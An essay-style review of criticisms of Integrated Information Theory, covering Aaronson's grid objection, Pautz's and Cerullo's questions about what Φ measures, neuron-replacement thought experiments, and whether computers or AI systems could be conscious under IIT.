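Tononi also tried to make the conscious grid seem plausible by asking Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it includes many locations, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. According to IIT, something physical must have causal relationships that match this structure, and a two-dimensional grid has them, whether its units are on or off.

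Aaronson first replied that seeing a wall is different from being one. He later accepted that Tononi had not confused the two, but said he could not work out what else the argument meant. A more charitable reading is that grid-like areas of the visual cortex produce our experience of space, so a similar grid elsewhere might produce an experience of space and nothing more. But this assumes that the cortical grid could produce that experience without the rest of the brain. If it contributes to experience only because of its connections to other areas, an isolated grid might experience nothing.

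Aaronson's better objection was that a rope also looks structured. Its points lie in order, some of them between others, yet under Tononi's theory a line of gates was not conscious. Barrett and colleagues describe later work on IIT that links a one-dimensional chain of units, each influencing the next in one direction, to the feeling that time flows. This makes the theory's treatment of grids and lines less arbitrary, but it also extends experience to additional simple systems.

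### More of what?

Pautz's own difficulty is with the phrase "amount of consciousness". Experiences vary in several ways, and he finds none that fits Φ:

- **Intensity and complexity.** Tononi says that a person looking at a blank wall can be highly conscious, but that experience is neither intense nor complex.
- **Determinacy**, or how precisely an experience presents things such as colours. This has a maximum, reached when no more specific shade is available to perception, while Φ has none.
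- **Access**, or how much of an experience the person can take up in thought. This has a maximum too, and a grid has no thoughts at all.
- **Repertoire**, or how many different experiences the system could have. Someone who lost their sense of smell while looking at a white screen would then become less conscious, even if their experience at that moment stayed exactly the same.

Pautz concludes that IIT's central claim has no clear meaning until its proponents say what Φ is supposed to measure. His point also weakens Aaronson's objection, because "the grid is more conscious than you" can't be absurd if nobody knows what it means. Cerullo had drawn a related conclusion, that Aaronson and Tononi were using the word "consciousness" for different things. But defending IIT this way undermines its main attraction, which was its promise of an exact quantity.

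Barrett and colleagues propose describing a system's consciousness along several dimensions, of which its average Φ over time is only one. Others include how much the contents of its experience vary and how complex their structure is. A large grid of inactive gates scores highly only on average Φ. Its experience never changes because its state never changes, and its uniform wiring would give it an experience of empty space without objects or even a sense of time. They conclude that such a grid has only a minimal form of consciousness, however large it is.

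The same reply can be made about Mayeux's ring. Mayeux proved that Φ is large when every unit is on. Each unit then has three active inputs, an odd number, so it stays on forever. If someone switches one unit off, three units will be off at the next step and the ring will begin to change. It remains a complex, but the theorem gives no lower bound on its Φ in those states.

This reply departs from version 4.0, in which Φ alone is the quantity of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues accept that it leaves Φ, which was Cerullo's target, open to challenge. They write that grids with high Φ "only challenge the utility of Φ itself, and not the entirety of IIT".

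## What Φ would measure, and what follows for conscious machines

Four years before Pautz asked what Φ is supposed to measure, Cerullo proposed that it may measure some kind of experience, but not the kind people have when they are awake.

### Two kinds of consciousness

Cerullo thinks that Aaronson and Tononi meant different things by consciousness when they disagreed about the grid. Aaronson wanted to understand the experience that guides behaviour in people and animals and disappears under anaesthesia. Cerullo calls this cognitive consciousness, because in mammals it occurs together with awareness, memory and planning. A grid has none of these, so any experience it had would occur without a mind. Cerullo calls that noncognitive consciousness, or protoconsciousness. The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg, from whom he takes the idea, suggested that such experiences would contain no "little pains"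 or "little specks of blue", only something very alien to us. On Cerullo's reading, Tononi says that the grid is noncognitively conscious and Aaronson denies that it is cognitively conscious, so both can be right.

The distinction resembles an earlier one by the philosopher Ned Block, between phenomenal consciousness (typically sensations, such as the pain of a toothache) and access consciousness (typically thoughts, beliefs and desires, such as the thought that one should call a dentist). Both occur in someone with a mind, so Cerullo counts both as cognitive. His own distinction is between experiences that belong to a mind and experiences that don't. One could object that the grid's experience would be phenomenal consciousness without access, in which case Cerullo's extra category is unnecessary. Block himself seems to have been unsure what IIT was about. He told Tononi after a talk in 2014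 that Tononi had a theory of something, but that it wasn't clear of what.

Cerullo's reading reconciles Tononi and Aaronson only by changing what Tononi said. Tononi puts photodiodes, grids and people on a single scale, and Aaronson objected that a grid could score higher than a person. If Φ measures only noncognitive consciousness, that objection no longer applies, but Tononi can no longer claim that Φ measures how conscious a person is. Cerullo is mostly describing what might be left of IIT if Aaronson is right.

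### Incoherent or irrelevant?

Cerullo argues that the concept of noncognitive consciousness may be incoherent because, as the philosopher Amy Kind objected, it seems to require experiences that nobody has. If the concept is coherent, Cerullo argues that it is probably irrelevant, because IIT does not say how noncognitive consciousness relates to the ordinary kind.

Cerullo's main example is a patient in a vegetative state, who shows no signs of awareness. Suppose doctors could measure the patient's Φ and found that it was high. The patient might be in pain, dreaming or fully awake, or might have only the kind of experience that a grid has, so the doctors would know no more about what matters than before the test. Cerullo also asks whether, if the nerves of the gut had a high Φ, a surgeon should refuse to remove the vagus nerve even to save the patient's life.

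IIT's proponents hold that there is one kind of consciousness, not two, and that it varies in amount and quality. In 2008 Tononi attributed exactly one bit of consciousness to a photodiode, with the simplest possible quality. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, describe the experience of a photodiode with a one-bit memory as a bare distinction between "this" and "not this". Even telling light from dark would take many more concepts. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, use a temperature comparison like Griffith's and conclude that such tiny complexes are not conscious in any meaningful sense.

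This answer weakens both halves of the dilemma. Tononi and Boly hold that an experience exists for itself and needs no separate entity to have it. They also point to meditative states that are vivid but contain no thoughts, objects or sense of self. These states suggest that experience can occur without thinking, although the people who report them have working minds before and after. As for relevance, IIT describes the structure of an experience as well as its amount, and in principle that structure would show whether a patient was in pain.

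In practice, nobody can work out the structure for a brain. Barrett and colleagues also find it hard to see how IIT could capture a sense of self, the ability to monitor one's own mental states, or the capacity for suffering, which is what the doctors most need to know about. A high Φ in the parts of the brain that support experience in healthy people might still be a hopeful sign, but largely because of the resemblance to healthy brains. Cerullo's example therefore counts against Φ as a medical test even if he is wrong that consciousness comes in two kinds.

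Barrett and colleagues offer "proto-consciousness" as a label for readers who dislike the theory's implication that tiny amounts of experience are everywhere. They would reserve "consciousness" for structures with enough complexity and the right contents to be at least somewhat comparable to an ordinary waking moment, which they say might ease worries about giving moral rights to too many things. Cerullo uses almost the same term for everything Φ measures, whereas they apply it only to the lower end of a continuous range, so the theory still covers human experience.

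### Replacing neurons with machines

The grid would be a case of high Φ without a mind. Cerullo also considers the reverse, a mind without Φ, by adapting two thought experiments from David Chalmers. They concern qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. Cerullo's version of the "fading qualia" argument runs as follows:

1. Tiny machines take over from a person's neurons one at a time. They pass signals on to the rest of the body, but a distant digital computer does their calculations and sends the results by radio. It runs a feed-forward program.
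2. Each machine responds exactly as the neuron would have, so the person's behaviour never changes. They go on admiring sunsets and saying that they feel fine.
3. When the last neuron has gone, Φ is zero, so according to IIT the person has no experience.
4. The experience must therefore have vanished suddenly, with the loss of one critical neuron, or faded gradually.
5. It is implausible that one neuron could make the difference between full experience and none.
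6. If the experience faded, the person would be aware of it but unable to say or do anything about it, which is also implausible.
7. So the experience never went away, and IIT is wrong.

The radio link is essential because IIT could allow that the person stayed conscious if the machines did their own calculations and had the same connections as the neurons. The physical organisation would then be much the same. Moving the calculations to a conventional computer removes that organisation while preserving the behaviour. Shanahan (2015) made the same modification in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, five months before Cerullo's paper appeared.

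In the "dancing qualia" version, the neurons stay in place, and a switch transfers control back and forth between them and the machines. According to IIT, parts of the person's experience would then appear and disappear without the person noticing anything they could report. Cerullo thinks this argument may be even stronger. He adds that IIT is especially vulnerable to it because the interruptions would break the unity of consciousness, which is one of the theory's axioms. He is mistaken about this, because the axiom is that each experience is a whole, not that experience must continue from one moment to the next.

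Unlike the grids, these arguments would count against the claim that Φ is *necessary* for consciousness, though Cerullo never says so. A commenter on Aaronson's post about Griffith had already pointed out an odd consequence of that claim: a simulated brain might be conscious if it ran on a flat grid of logic gates, but certainly not if it ran on a machine with a one-dimensional tape, even if both behaved identically.

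### Would Φ really be zero?

In his third step, Cerullo confuses a program with the machine that runs it. Feed-forward systems have a Φ of zero, but in IIT, Φ depends on a system's physical components. An ordinary computer running a feed-forward program is not a feed-forward system, because its processor writes to memory and reads from it again, so signals loop. Tononi and Koch suspect such a computer would break down into many small complexes, each with a low Φ. Shanahan was more careful than Cerullo here and said Φ would become "negligible".

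A weaker version of the argument still holds after this correction. If the person's experience continued unchanged, a rich experience would not need a large Φ, though it might still need some Φ.

Cerullo would need physically feed-forward hardware to get Φ to exactly zero, like the zombie network that Oizumi and colleagues described. That network was much larger than the looped original, but Hanson and Walker (2019) showed in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* that a feed-forward system with zero Φ can go through the same sequence of states as its supposedly conscious counterpart without being any larger.

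The fifth step is also weaker than it looks. Tononi and Koch predict that if surgeons could gradually reduce communication between the two halves of a brain, at some point a minimal further reduction would split one experience into two. Someone who already accepts such jumps might also accept that one neuron could be critical. Few people would believe this, but it does not contradict IIT.

### Could someone fail to notice?

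Cerullo says that the person would be aware of their fading experience but unable to express it. It is hard to see where this awareness could come from. The machines do everything the neurons did, including whatever could produce the judgement "my experience is fading", but they don't produce that judgement. More plausibly, the person would sincerely believe nothing had changed.

Seth (2025) similarly argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a change in experience is not always an experience of change. (Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, also co-wrote the review by Barrett and colleagues.) People can miss large changes in what they see, but that is a much smaller error than being wrong about whether they see anything at all.

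Shanahan's version focuses on this error. He imagines someone performing the procedure on Tononi without Tononi's knowledge, and calls the result Twin Tononi. The twin still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. When someone shows him a scan of his head, he must doubt the scan, deny his own consciousness or give up his view that digital simulations lack experience. Shanahan expects him to give up the view, because Tononi and Koch call their own consciousness the one fact they are absolutely certain of. IIT's defenders would have to say that the twin is wrong about himself. But the same chain of causes leads each man to say that he is conscious, and Shanahan argues that Φ plays no part in it, so if the twin is wrong, it is unclear why we should trust the original.

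Tononi and Boly would reject the claim that Φ plays no part. They hold that only conscious entities exist in the full sense and that only what exists can cause anything. A person's experience therefore causes the words "I am conscious", whereas in the twin many tiny entities would cause the same words. A defender could add that the finished twin isn't mistaken, because nobody is there to be mistaken. That reply doesn't cover someone halfway through the procedure, who would still have some experience and would sincerely describe it as complete. Defenders of IIT can accept that result, but it is uncomfortable for a theory that begins with what people find when they examine their own experience.

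Shanahan also offers a bet in which Tononi would receive $10,000 to be tortured while a computer ran his brain, and the computer would erase the memory before his neurons took over again. Shanahan thinks that not even the most committed supporter of IIT would agree. He may be right, but refusing would be sensible for anyone who thought the theory had even a small chance of being false.

### Doubts about the thought experiment

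In 2019 Doerig and colleagues made a similar argument that IIT must be false or untestable, because a looped system and a feed-forward one can behave identically even though only the first is conscious according to IIT. Tononi and Boly, who defend IIT, reply that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. If behaviour defines consciousness, systems that behave identically are equally conscious by definition, but if introspection defines it, they say, internal organisation matters.

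Seth reports a similar objection from Block to the neuron-replacement argument. If consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, something would happen to it as the neurons were replaced, and finding this strange does not show that it is false.

Seth also doubts that exact replacements are possible. Neurons depend on their metabolism, on electric fields and on very precise timing. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, so artificial neurons would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism. If the replacements behaved slightly differently, the person's behaviour would change too, and there would be less reason to think that the person's consciousness stayed the same. Seth concludes that we learn little about the real world by imagining perfect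 duplicates if the laws of nature rule them out.

This is a good defence for someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue, but it is less useful to proponents of IIT, who make their own case with perfect functional duplicates. If they argue that a computer could do everything a person does without having experiences, they cannot easily dismiss Shanahan's twin by denying that a computer could do all that.

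### IIT's verdict on computers

Tononi and Koch argue that simulating a brain does not produce experience, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space around the computer. The computer itself is physical and could have some Φ, but they expect it to contain only small complexes because each transistor interacts directly with only a few others.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested this reasoning on small systems of on-off units. A basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, simulated another system exactly. According to IIT, the two did not have the same experience, whatever the simulated system did. Tononi and Boly report that the computer divided into small modules whose structure stayed largely the same whatever it simulated, and that the result holds for computers of any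 size. They conclude that computers may soon do everything people do without experiencing anything.

The same rule applies to AI programs. Under IIT, consciousness depends on the chip, so a program with many internal loops would be no more conscious than one with none if both ran on the same chip. Tononi and Koch describe the feed-forward networks used in deep learning as zombies with zero Φ, but this fits poorly with their principle, since such networks usually run as software on ordinary computers.

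Some researchers who work with IIT still consider the question open. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) agrees that the functions computers perform do not make them conscious, but says that researchers have yet to study whether their physical causal powers might. Caution seems right, because a proof about idealised on-off units does not settle what happens in a real chip. As Barrett and colleagues argue, Φ is no better defined for a real chip than for a brain.

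IIT does allow for some conscious machines. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain whose causal structure closely matched that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are. So two machines could run the same simulation and differ completely in experience because of their hardware. Tononi and Boly also think that organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, might become highly conscious without behaving intelligently if engineers gave them the organisation of the back of the cortex. In Cerullo's terms, such an organoid would have noncognitive consciousness, while a human-level AI on a conventional computer would have cognition without consciousness.

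### What rejecting Φ leaves open

Cerullo tells researchers in artificial intelligence that IIT "does not banish the ghosts from their machines". He is responding to the argument that, if IIT is true, conventional computers cannot have experience like ours. If IIT is unsupported, so is that argument, but its conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Seth, for example, doubts that AI will be conscious without relying on Φ. He suspects that consciousness depends on being alive and considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories, though more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

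An argument that computers can be conscious needs a further premise, usually computational functionalism. Most of Cerullo's paper does not support that premise. Its objections that the photodiode thought experiment is weak and that a grid can have an absurdly large Φ could both be right whether or not computation is enough for consciousness.

The replacement arguments are the exception. If they succeed, a person whose neurons have all been replaced is still conscious, with a conventional computer performing the neurons' functions. But this would show only that an exact functional copy of a human brain can be conscious. We could infer little from it about AI systems that are organised differently, even ones that converse as well as people do.

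Cerullo leans towards theories that tie consciousness to cognitive functions, such as global workspace theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that conventional systems could apparently implement mechanisms that select information and distribute it for further processing. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) proposed assessing existing AI systems in detail against several prominent neuroscientific theories. Seth points out that they considered only theories compatible with computational functionalism and said their conclusions depended on that view. They therefore do not assess systems against IIT.

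*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) observes that it is a matter of interpretation whether neurobiological theories other than integrated information theory also require a particular physical implementation. Software could satisfy a workspace theory that requires only that a system distribute information in the right way, but if the theory requires the physical interactions that distribute information in a brain, a conventional computer might fail its test too, for reasons unrelated to Φ.
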